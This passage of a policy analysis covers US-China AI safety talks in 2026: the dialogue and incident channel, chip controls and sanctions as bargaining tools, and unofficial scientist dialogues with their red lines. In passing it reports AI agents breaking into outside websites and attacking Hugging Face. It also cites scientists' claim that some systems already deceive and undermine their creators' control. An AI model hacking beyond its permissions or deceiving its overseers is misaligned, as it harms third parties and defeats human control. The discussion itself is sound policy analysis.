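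Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. In a summary published late the next evening, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for incidents (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's version, quoted in the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, describes the same dialogue and channel but calls the technology AI.

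Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A few days later, a Chinese spokesperson said that China was willing to continue exchanges through the dialogue, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### Two agendas for November

China's state broadcaster runs a social media account that often explains Beijing's negotiating positions. After the summit, 玉渊谭天, in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, cited people involved on the Chinese side who said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries would turn to specifics in November. The account named three subjects:

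- standards for classifying and grading AI risks, including what counts as a serious loss of control;
- rules for reporting incidents, covering what to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government does not report;
- a place for AI in wider exchanges, with more countries taking part.

Bessent set out the American agenda on 10 November in a speech at a National Committee on US-China Relations dinner in New York. According to the Reuters report *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and ways of keeping human judgment in command. He also mentioned the incident channel and said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Ambassador Xie spoke at the same dinner. *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), on the Hong Kong broadcaster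 Phoenix's site (凤凰网), quotes him only in general terms, on expanding cooperation in trade, technology and culture.

The two lists overlap on incident reporting. China's wish to involve more countries conflicts with Kratsios's objection to global governance. Bessent's offer on testing is more promising, because China had been left out of the testing work at Bletchley. Singer had recommended starting with testing, and he pointed out that the Shanghai AI Laboratory now runs its own tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the results resembled his company's.

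Former US officials who have negotiated with Beijing are less hopeful. Kimmel asked seven of them to rate twelve possible topics, and they gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and using new models to repair open-source software. Six people active in unofficial AI dialogues were more optimistic about nearly every topic. Kimmel found most of the participants through professional contacts, so the poll is only a rough guide.

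### Shenzhen, and what Bessent says was agreed

On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted remote access from China to advanced chips in foreign data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Trump and Xi still met for an hour three days later, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen.

Xinhua's account of the meeting, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), includes one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not report him saying anything about armed forces.

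The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on something more specific. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes the agreement in two ways. He says that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI, and also that neither country should launch a "major military operation" unless a person is involved. The first version would require a person to be involved when a drone chooses a target during a battle. The second would let the drone choose by itself if a person had ordered the operation.

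The US-funded broadcaster VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with either version. Bessent was close to the talks and is unlikely to have invented the subject, but he was presenting the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements. Until Beijing also describes the agreement, there is no text that either army could follow or that either government could accuse the other of breaking. The Lima statement was narrower, but the White House published it.

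### The November session and the incident channel

It is unclear whether the next session took place by the end of November. Only 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site, gives a precise date. It says that both sides had confirmed 27 November but names no official who did so. On 24 November, a picture caption in 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said the session was set for that month. Caixin's editors evidently did not think the Shenzhen summit had been the promised session, though the caption may repeat old wording.

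The Commerce Ministry would be the natural body to announce it. When the two countries' new working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, the ministry announced the meeting the next day, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. A similar notice about AI would settle the matter. On 1 December, the ministry complained that the US Treasury, Bessent's department, had imposed sanctions on a Chinese AI start-up over alleged theft of trade secrets, according to *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政* in 世界新聞網, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States.

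Even less is known about the incident channel. The presidents agreed to create it, but the White House did not define an incident, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what notifications each side would owe the other. In mid-November, Stephen Wu, an investment manager quoted in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, was still asking "who sits at each end". Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but their staff would not necessarily be the ones answering alerts at any hour.

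Washington or Beijing could use the channel to assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into outside websites in 2026, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how either government could give that assurance if a similar intrusion hit sensitive infrastructure. A call would help only if the other side answered and believed the caller. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call, according to Kimmel.

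A government that warns its rival about an escaped agent also reveals what the agent can do and how badly the developer guarded it, which gives the government a reason not to report. It also may not know about the incident unless the company tells it promptly. The Chinese proposal for consequences when a government fails to report addresses the reluctance to report, but only if the other side can find out that an incident happened.

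### Why the talks happened when they did

The United States was also ahead during the freeze, so a lead cannot be sufficient for talks. The measurements also give little support for the idea that only a large lead brings them about. Epoch AI's average lag of seven months covers a period that includes both the Geneva talks and most of the freeze, and CAISI found a lag of about eight months shortly before the Beijing summit. The tests differ, but there is no sign that the gap jumped before talks resumed.

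Leaders' beliefs about the American lead in AI may matter more than evaluators' measurements of it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says that Trump's confidence in the lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions. That is a plausible account of how Trump felt in 2026. But he was also president for more than a year of the freeze, so it explains the timing only if he had since become more confident.

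It is harder to say whether a lead is necessary, because the United States has been ahead at every official meeting on AI so far. A lead was not necessary in nuclear diplomacy, since Washington and Moscow agreed on SALT I when they were near parity. Kimmel sees a more direct parallel in China, which is building towards nuclear parity instead of negotiating limits while behind, and may do the same with AI. If so, serious limits would have to wait until the American lead had shrunk.

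Alarm about particular models better explains why the talks resumed, because that alarm grew in the spring of 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and Bessent cited it in the interview where he described the coming talks. Some Chinese experts were alarmed too. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-linked think tank, used Mythos as an example of how fast the risks were growing.

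Still, Zhao Hai had asked for official talks three months before Mythos appeared. Alarming news had also come during the freeze without leading to talks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of an espionage campaign. That case gave Americans a reason to fear China, whereas Mythos showed that anyone with such a model might attack banks or power grids in either country. Alarm may lead to talks only when both governments feel threatened by the same thing.

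The dates of leaders' meetings match the timing of AI talks most closely. Presidents Biden and Trump met Xi in person six times between November 2023 and November 2026, and AI featured in the results of every meeting except the one in Busan, if Bessent is right about Shenzhen. Some of this match is to be expected, since agreements between presidents are usually announced when they meet. Leaders' meetings also don't explain the Geneva talks, which took place six months from the nearest summit.

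Officials' behaviour is better evidence, because they can meet at any time. They missed Bessent's target of mid-July. That month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which would have been a good reason for an urgent session if alarm determined when officials met. The officials met on 20 September, four days before Xi arrived at the White House. The summer's incidents probably explain why an alert system was under discussion by then. Kimmel suggests that both governments may want such talks in order to add one more item to the results of a difficult summit.

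Elections seem to have mattered less than summits. The Republicans lost ground in the midterms shortly before the Shenzhen summit, but Trump remained as friendly toward Xi as before. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the presidents expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, and that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. If officials keep holding AI sessions after that without a summit to prepare for, the timing of summits will look less important. It will be harder to judge how much the US lead in AI matters unless Chinese models draw level and Washington has to decide whether to keep talking.

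## Chips, sanctions and other pressure as bargaining tools

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China, and his department directed the rule of 16 November 2026 that limits China's remote use of American chips. Whether such a rule helps him in the talks depends on what Beijing thinks it would gain by making concessions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American controls do China 10 units of harm and that a safety commitment would do it 6. If Beijing thinks Washington would lift the controls in return with probability p, it gains from the commitment only if 10p is more than 6, so p has to be above 0.6. If the controls did 20 units of harm, p would only have to be above 0.3. But if Beijing expects the controls to stay whatever it does, p is zero, and more pressure gives it no reason to make the commitment.

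Pressure can also get a government to attend talks without agreeing to anything, or to agree without complying. The government may attend only to learn what the other side is planning, or sign a promise because it expects nobody to check.

### What Washington can withhold

Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy with an American licence. Washington could grant licences in instalments as a reward, and stop if China breaks its commitments. After Trump allowed H200 sales in December 2025, his administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies by the end of May, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026).

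The Commerce Department showed Nvidia its draft conditions for these sales early in 2026. Nvidia collected comments from Alibaba and ByteDance, and its top lawyer passed them to American officials. Washington was thus negotiating indirectly with Chinese AI developers over what they would accept in return for chips before the two governments resumed their dialogue, and it could have asked for safety testing. The department says the final conditions "protected national security", but there is no sign that they covered the safety of the models.

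The H200 may not be much of a reward. In November, Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to its efforts to build its own chips, The Straits Times reported. Chinese developers seem keener on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Trump suggested that the United States could sell those to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That gives Beijing a reason to wait for the Blackwell chips but no reason to change its policy on AI safety.

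The November rule extends export controls on chips to rented computing power. Previously, a Chinese developer could rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to import. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese-owned company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about as much as 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Linked data centres count together, and the rule also covers chips already in place if their owner starts renting them to such a customer. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need licences, with exceptions for American companies.

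Losing overseas computing power could hurt some Chinese developers badly. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all of its overseas capacity, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which relies on unnamed sources. But Moonshot can't sign a safety agreement on China's behalf, and it can look for other suppliers. It is reportedly trying to rent more computing power in Europe and planning to approach Chinese chipmakers.

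The Commerce Department's rule on remote access is meant to stop companies from getting round existing controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The document names nothing that China could do to have the rule lifted. The licensing process could still become a bargaining tool. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and officials will review requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Washington could approve access only for developers that test their models and publish the results. Rented computing power suits such a bargain better than exported chips because the supplier can switch it off.

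Bessent's threat of sanctions in July 2026 was conditional. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Bessent then warned that when distillation amounted to theft, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. Exports to foreign organisations on the Entity List need a licence, so being listed could cut Moonshot off from American chips, software and cloud services. Moonshot says K3 improved because of original changes to its architecture.

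A company could avoid these sanctions by not distilling American models, without running any safety tests. It is also doubtful that the threat stopped distillation. One of The Business Times' sources says that Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models after Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to distil. If that is true, technical barriers changed which models Moonshot copied, but the threat did not stop the copying.

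In October, Washington imposed sanctions over trade secrets stolen from Google. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that they targeted both a start-up whose founder had stolen the secrets and a venture firm accused of funding it. The venture firm denies having invested.

### What Beijing can withhold

China's strongest economic tool is its control of critical minerals. According to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, China produces about 80% of the world's natural graphite and 99% of its primary low-purity gallium, which is used in chips and military equipment. In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium and some other minerals to the United States in retaliation for wider chip controls. It suspended the ban a year later as part of a trade truce.

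China has shown that export controls can change US policy. In September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths, and both governments then suspended their measures. Each could lift restrictions that the other badly wanted lifted. No comparable exchange has involved AI safety.

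The minerals give China less leverage if it cuts them off. A cutoff would end the truce, which also protects Chinese exporters from higher tariffs, and push American buyers to find other suppliers. On 24 November, eight days after the chip rule came out, Beijing extended the suspension of its mineral ban. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that China "retains a re-escalation switch" in case the next American step goes further.

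Access to the Chinese market gives Beijing another way to reward and punish. On the day Beijing extended the suspension, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines announced an order for 50 Boeing jets. A week after the October sanctions, the Commerce Ministry published draft rules against foreign theft of Chinese trade secrets. The rules would let the ministry ban offenders from investing in, trading with or sending staff to China, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026).

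China's open-weight models give it influence because American companies like to use them and American officials worry about them. Beijing could offer to hold back the weights of a dangerous model, though it has shown no public sign of doing so. Washington is meanwhile reducing its dependence. On 20 October, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, including tools built on its open code, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). The fewer Americans use Chinese models, the less China can gain by threatening to stop sharing them, though the danger that criminals will use them remains.

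China can also refuse to talk, as it did over nuclear weapons in 2024. Refusing AI talks would deprive Washington of information. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials value AI safety talks for what they reveal about China's advances and weaknesses.

### What the Chinese side asks for

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University set out three conditions for cooperation in May, which *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes:

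- Both sides should share safety information, such as incident reports and methods of testing models. China would not accept "compliance frameworks defined unilaterally by the US".
- The talks should stick to high-risk subjects, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models or cloud services as security threats.
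- Global AI governance should include developing countries and not become a closed club.

Cai did not make lifting chip controls a condition. But the November rule restricts cloud services in the name of national security, which is exactly what she had warned against.

Xi Jinping made a similar point at an AI conference in Shanghai in July. He said the world must "ensure that AI is always under human control", but opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others". *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes these remarks and reports a blunter warning from Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's social media account, that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

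Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University worries about retaliation. In the summer, a Chinese government database of software flaws listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes these events as part of a cycle that also included American restrictions on Chinese robots and power equipment. Alibaba cited security, so it is hard to say how much of the ban was retaliation, but it was a loss for safety cooperation either way. If Claude did have such a flaw, the two countries could have discussed it through the kind of notification channel Xiao recommends.

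Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. But in November, Washington issued the chip rule just before the Shenzhen summit. China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and the Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

### Looking for a safety concession

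| American step | Chinese response | AI talks or promises that followed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025: controls extended to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Controls on rare earths | None, though both sides shelved their measures |
| December 2025: H200 sales allowed | Few orders, according to Bessent | Agreement in May 2026 to hold a dialogue |
| July 2026: sanctions threatened over distillation | Threat of countermeasures | First session of the dialogue in September |
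| October 2026: sanctions over Google's secrets, and DeepSeek removed from federal systems | Draft rules on trade secrets | Chinese call to make good use of the dialogue |
| November 2026: remote access restricted | Threat of countermeasures, but minerals ban still suspended | Promise on military AI, according to Bessent |

American pressure has not driven China away from official talks. The Commerce Ministry condemned the October measures but said it hoped Washington would "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Pressure doesn't seem to explain China's willingness to talk, though, since Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who favours much tighter controls, writes that Beijing had long wanted such a dialogue.

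The best candidate for a concession won by pressure is the promise Bessent reported after Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions. It came three days after the new chip rule. But the rule included no demands about military AI, and Xi had already made a narrower promise about nuclear weapons in 2024. Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition". He had credited the American lead for the talks in May, so he would probably have credited the chip rule if he thought it had helped.

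There is better evidence that China has influenced American controls. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House kept DeepSeek and other Chinese companies off the Entity List before a meeting between Trump and Xi to avoid raising tensions. In November, Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed other restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026). The day he left for Shenzhen, Trump told reporters, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there."

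There is little record of compliance because the United States and China have promised each other so little on AI. The chip trade suggests that enforcement would be difficult. Reuters reported that a university with close ties to the Chinese military bought H200s in October even though it was on an American export blacklist. A promise about how a company tests its models would be much harder to police than chip sales, since chips are physical objects with serial numbers and licensed sellers. China's Commerce Ministry, meanwhile, says the November rule departs from what the two presidents agreed (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

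### Narrow talks with maximum pressure

McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* makes the most detailed case for pressure. He thinks Beijing sees safety talks mainly as a way to get technology, and that it will not accept real limits while it believes it can catch up. He would therefore limit the talks to safety and refuse to discuss export controls. Outside the talks, he would have Washington close every loophole in the controls, which he thinks could widen the American lead in AI from eight months to 18 or 24.

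McGuire expects that at that point Beijing would fear American AI and want an agreement that put even modest limits on it. China would also be more likely to comply, because Washington's better models would help the US detect and punish cheating.

This plan does offer China American restraint, but Washington would have little reason to grant it. According to the bargaining models, a government that is two years ahead and pulling away can expect better terms by waiting, and McGuire doesn't explain why it would limit itself. He says that any agreement made today would be impossible to verify, but he doesn't explain how a better model would find a secret training run in a Chinese data centre.

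His history also weighs against his conclusion. He writes that American and Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and produced two agreements within nine months of it. The United States was ahead both before and after the crisis, but the crisis made both leaders more frightened. McGuire rejects waiting for a similar shock in AI as too dangerous, which is reasonable, but he has no example of a wider gap leading to agreements. He also reports that Chinese military strategists believe arms-control concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Officials who share that belief may be especially unwilling to make concessions from a weak position.

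The November rule will partly test the plan, though a few weeks of it can't show whether the plan works. If The Business Times' sources are right, Kimi K4 may not appear until mid-2027, about a year after K3, so the American lead could grow. But Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems that use its chips. Paul Triolo, the analyst who criticised Anthropic's tone, told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If it can, China will have less reason to bargain for American chips.

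### Chips for safety

The opposite approach is to ease the chip controls in return for safety commitments. Singer wants Washington to keep rejecting that deal, and he considers a broader bargain to end the AI competition neither realistic nor desirable.

Singer argues the point only briefly, but the rest of his article suggests a reason. He thinks China now takes extreme risks seriously for its own sake, so Washington need not offer it anything to discuss them. Thorbecke, who also opposes trading chip access for safety promises, cites figures from the research group Concordia AI that give this some support. The number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety published each month rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, though no chip deal required it. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported any safety test results with a release over the past year, so self-interest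 has not been enough to get the other five to do so.

Self-interest is also weakest where a safety measure mainly protects foreigners. A Chinese company that withholds the weights of a model good at hacking loses customers, while many of the people it protects live abroad. China might want something in return, and chips are an obvious candidate.

The deal still has practical problems. Once the United States has shipped the chips, it can't take them back if China breaks its promise. Trading chips for safety measures also gives China a reason to hold back measures it would have adopted anyway.

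Trump may not be able to keep his side of the bargain either. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences for advanced chips, and another bill would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises. This lowers p in the opening example, so Beijing should offer less for a promise of relief than it would have a year earlier.

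We can't tell from the H200 sales whether trading chips for safety commitments would work, because Washington doesn't seem to have asked for any such commitment in return. The sales also left it with less to offer in a future trade.

### Keeping chips out of the room

The third approach, which US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer has described, is to discuss chips and AI safety in separate meetings. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University also favours it. He said that dealing with exports of high-end chips elsewhere "may help create a better atmosphere for talks", as quoted in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Sun does not speak for the government, but his view is notable for a Chinese expert because China's delegation in Geneva in 2024 had wanted to discuss the chip export controls.

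Sun and McGuire both want chips off the agenda of the safety talks. Sun would let China seek relief from chip controls in another forum, while McGuire wants Washington to tighten the controls in the meantime and not negotiate over them at all. Chinese delegates could attend either set of talks, but they would have more reason to be candid in Sun's, because the Americans there would not be promising ever tighter controls.

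The two governments came close to separating chips from AI safety in Shenzhen. According to CNA, chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks to Xi or in China's account of the meeting, which did mention human control of AI. Zhao, the Fudan scholar, thinks Beijing is deliberately keeping the chip dispute apart from the trade truce. So a serious new restriction did not stop the leaders from discussing safety, although the discussion produced little.

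Separating the AI dialogue from the trade talks is harder at lower levels, because Bessent and He Lifeng lead both. Beijing may also find it hard to tell which Americans can make a deal. In November, Bessent publicly criticised the Commerce Department for being slow to restrict some chip sales, and Guo Shan told CNA that Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to". She thinks a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China has made safety talks less likely.

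Keeping chips out of the talks gives China no new reason to accept limits. This approach suits subjects on which both sides would gain without further incentives, such as methods of testing models or warnings about escaped agents. To secure a costly promise from China, such as withholding the weights of a profitable model, Washington would probably have to offer chips or some other reward.

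## Unofficial dialogues with Chinese scientists and policy experts

The organisers of unofficial dialogues can't issue chip licences or lift sanctions, so they have almost nothing to bargain with, but Chinese experts still take part. Senior AI scientists from China and the West have met five times since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Security specialists from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held 14 rounds of talks since 2019. It is much harder to show that these meetings changed what either government did.

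### Five meetings of scientists

Four scientists founded IDAIS. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell teaches at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from AI companies, supports the series, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

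| Meeting | Partners | Main subject | New in the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Russell's centre at Berkeley, FAR AI, Ditchley Foundation | Risks of advanced AI in general | Registration of powerful models, and a third of research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of AI | Limits on what AI may do | Five red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | Enforcing the red lines | Safety cases and research on verification |
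| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems | A warning about systems that already exist |
| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Attacks by criminals and terrorists using AI | Legally required testing and delays for models that are good at hacking |

*Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release by Russell's centre, CHAI, gives the text of the first statement and lists its 19 signatories. The signatories wrote that AI may pose "an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". They asked governments to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require developers to accept independent audits. They also wanted governments to define red lines, without saying where these should be, and to be able to shut down any system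 that crossed one, along with all its copies.

The scientists supplied the lines in Beijing five months later. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- act to increase its power and influence "unduly";
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
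- be able to carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The line on deception protects the others, because a regulator can't rely on tests of a model that hides what it can do. But words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" leave a lot to interpretation. The signatories acknowledged that someone still had to turn the lines into tests, and they wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross the lines. They also proposed denying a country access to global markets unless an international audit found that its AI rules met the common standard. This is leverage too, but all countries would apply it to any country that fell short, including the leader in AI.

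In Venice the participants worked on enforcement, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). They proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. A model below the threshold would need only light testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. States could also require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trained the model further.

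The Venice group also asked for research on how one state could check another's claims about AI. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) lists outside audits, software records and mechanisms built into chips as possible methods. It calls for them to be "privacy-preserving", so that an inspector could confirm, without seeing the model, that a developer had run a safety test. If such methods worked, they would ease the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, where inspections that catch cheating also expose the inspected side. Most of the methods still needed inventing or testing, and the signatories asked governments and philanthropists to fund the work.

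The Shanghai meeting was about deception. The signatories wrote that "some AI systems today already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) notes that earlier IDAIS statements had mostly placed such risks in the future. Concordia AI is a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the statement.

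By the time of the London meeting, the scientists were worried about the next twelve months, when they predicted that people with very few resources would gain some hacking abilities that only states had possessed. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reports this prediction and includes the full text. The scientists wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay, and they wanted these rules in a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". For open-weight models, they recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, which would affect Chinese developers most.

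The London text contains no red lines. In Beijing, the scientists had said that no AI system should be able to carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself. Two years later, they wrote that frontier systems could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, and that some damage was now likely. They seem to have moved from forbidding a capability to limiting the harm it does. Three months after that statement, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Whether any of this crosses the Beijing line depends on how much the AI did alone and how much loss counts as serious, and no institution is responsible for deciding.

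### How the scientists write a statement

Tsinghua AIR's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) reports that participants in Venice based their text on the first day's sessions, which covered subjects such as warning thresholds and verification. On the second day, they presented the signed text to policymakers, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. Participants at the earlier Beijing meeting presented their text to senior Chinese officials and company heads, and *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The London participants drafted and signed their text within three days, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

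About 30 people signed the Venice statement. When that many people from rival countries agree on a text in a few days, they will probably leave out whatever divides them. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements don't mention export controls, for example, although Chinese officials brought them up when they met Americans in Geneva.

The organisers publish the statements in English and Chinese, and the two versions don't always match. In the English text from 2023, developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems will not cross the red lines. In the Chinese text, they must prove this to get the regulators' approval, which sounds more like a licensing system. In the English version of the London statement, the stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives". In the official Chinese translation on Tsinghua AIR's site, they are hundreds of billions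 of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This is probably a translation error rather than a disagreement, but a similar error in a treaty or an incident report could cause real trouble.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and its glossary

Language was a problem for the policy experts too. Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) began their dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. Brookings (2025) says that early in the series the lack of agreed definitions kept the participants from understanding each other's views precisely. The teams meet in third countries and met online during the pandemic. Two private foundations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the dialogue.

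The US and Chinese teams decided to write a glossary. At their ninth meeting, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed the first six entries, including "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published, rather than looking for a definition both sides could accept, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (April 2024). A year later, again in Munich, the two sides put forward 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

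The glossary came out in August 2024, and the teams updated it in January 2026. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* describes two parallel glossaries, one by American experts and one by Chinese experts, so China Daily's term "shared glossary" could mislead readers. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the point was to understand "why we define things differently".

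Parallel definitions are useful for drafting or interpreting a promise. With both countries' definitions, negotiators could see that Bessent's two versions of the Shenzhen agreement on military AI are different promises, though they would still have to choose one.

China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, claims that the glossary's definitions are more precise than those either government uses. This seems doubtful for the first entries, which the teams compiled from government definitions. Li more convincingly points out that no mechanism carries the definitions into the US standards agency's work.

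Li also argues that research cooperation on AI governance "intensified" while official cooperation broke down. The two best-documented dialogue series give little support for this. Brookings and Tsinghua held their ninth round in February 2024 and their twelfth a year later. The total was 14 in June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), so the teams held only two more rounds in 16 months. IDAIS met twice in 2024 and once in 2025. Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2025, up from 15 the year before, though these were conference sessions rather than closed dialogues. The contacts survived the freeze between the two governments but don't seem to have grown much.

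### Rehearsing an accident in Thailand

In May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva, American and Chinese experts with close ties to their governments met in Thailand to discuss military AI. This dialogue series appears to be separate from the Brookings one, because its agenda first included AI around 2018. Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, and an unnamed former senior official described the dialogue in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*.

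According to the former official, the Chinese participants at first preferred to discuss broad principles. The Americans used invented cases to show why principles were not enough. In one exercise, involving two countries called Green-Land and Blue-Land, one country's weapon hits a plane and kills a pilot from the other. The country that owns the weapon says that nobody intended the attack and that the algorithm made a mistake.

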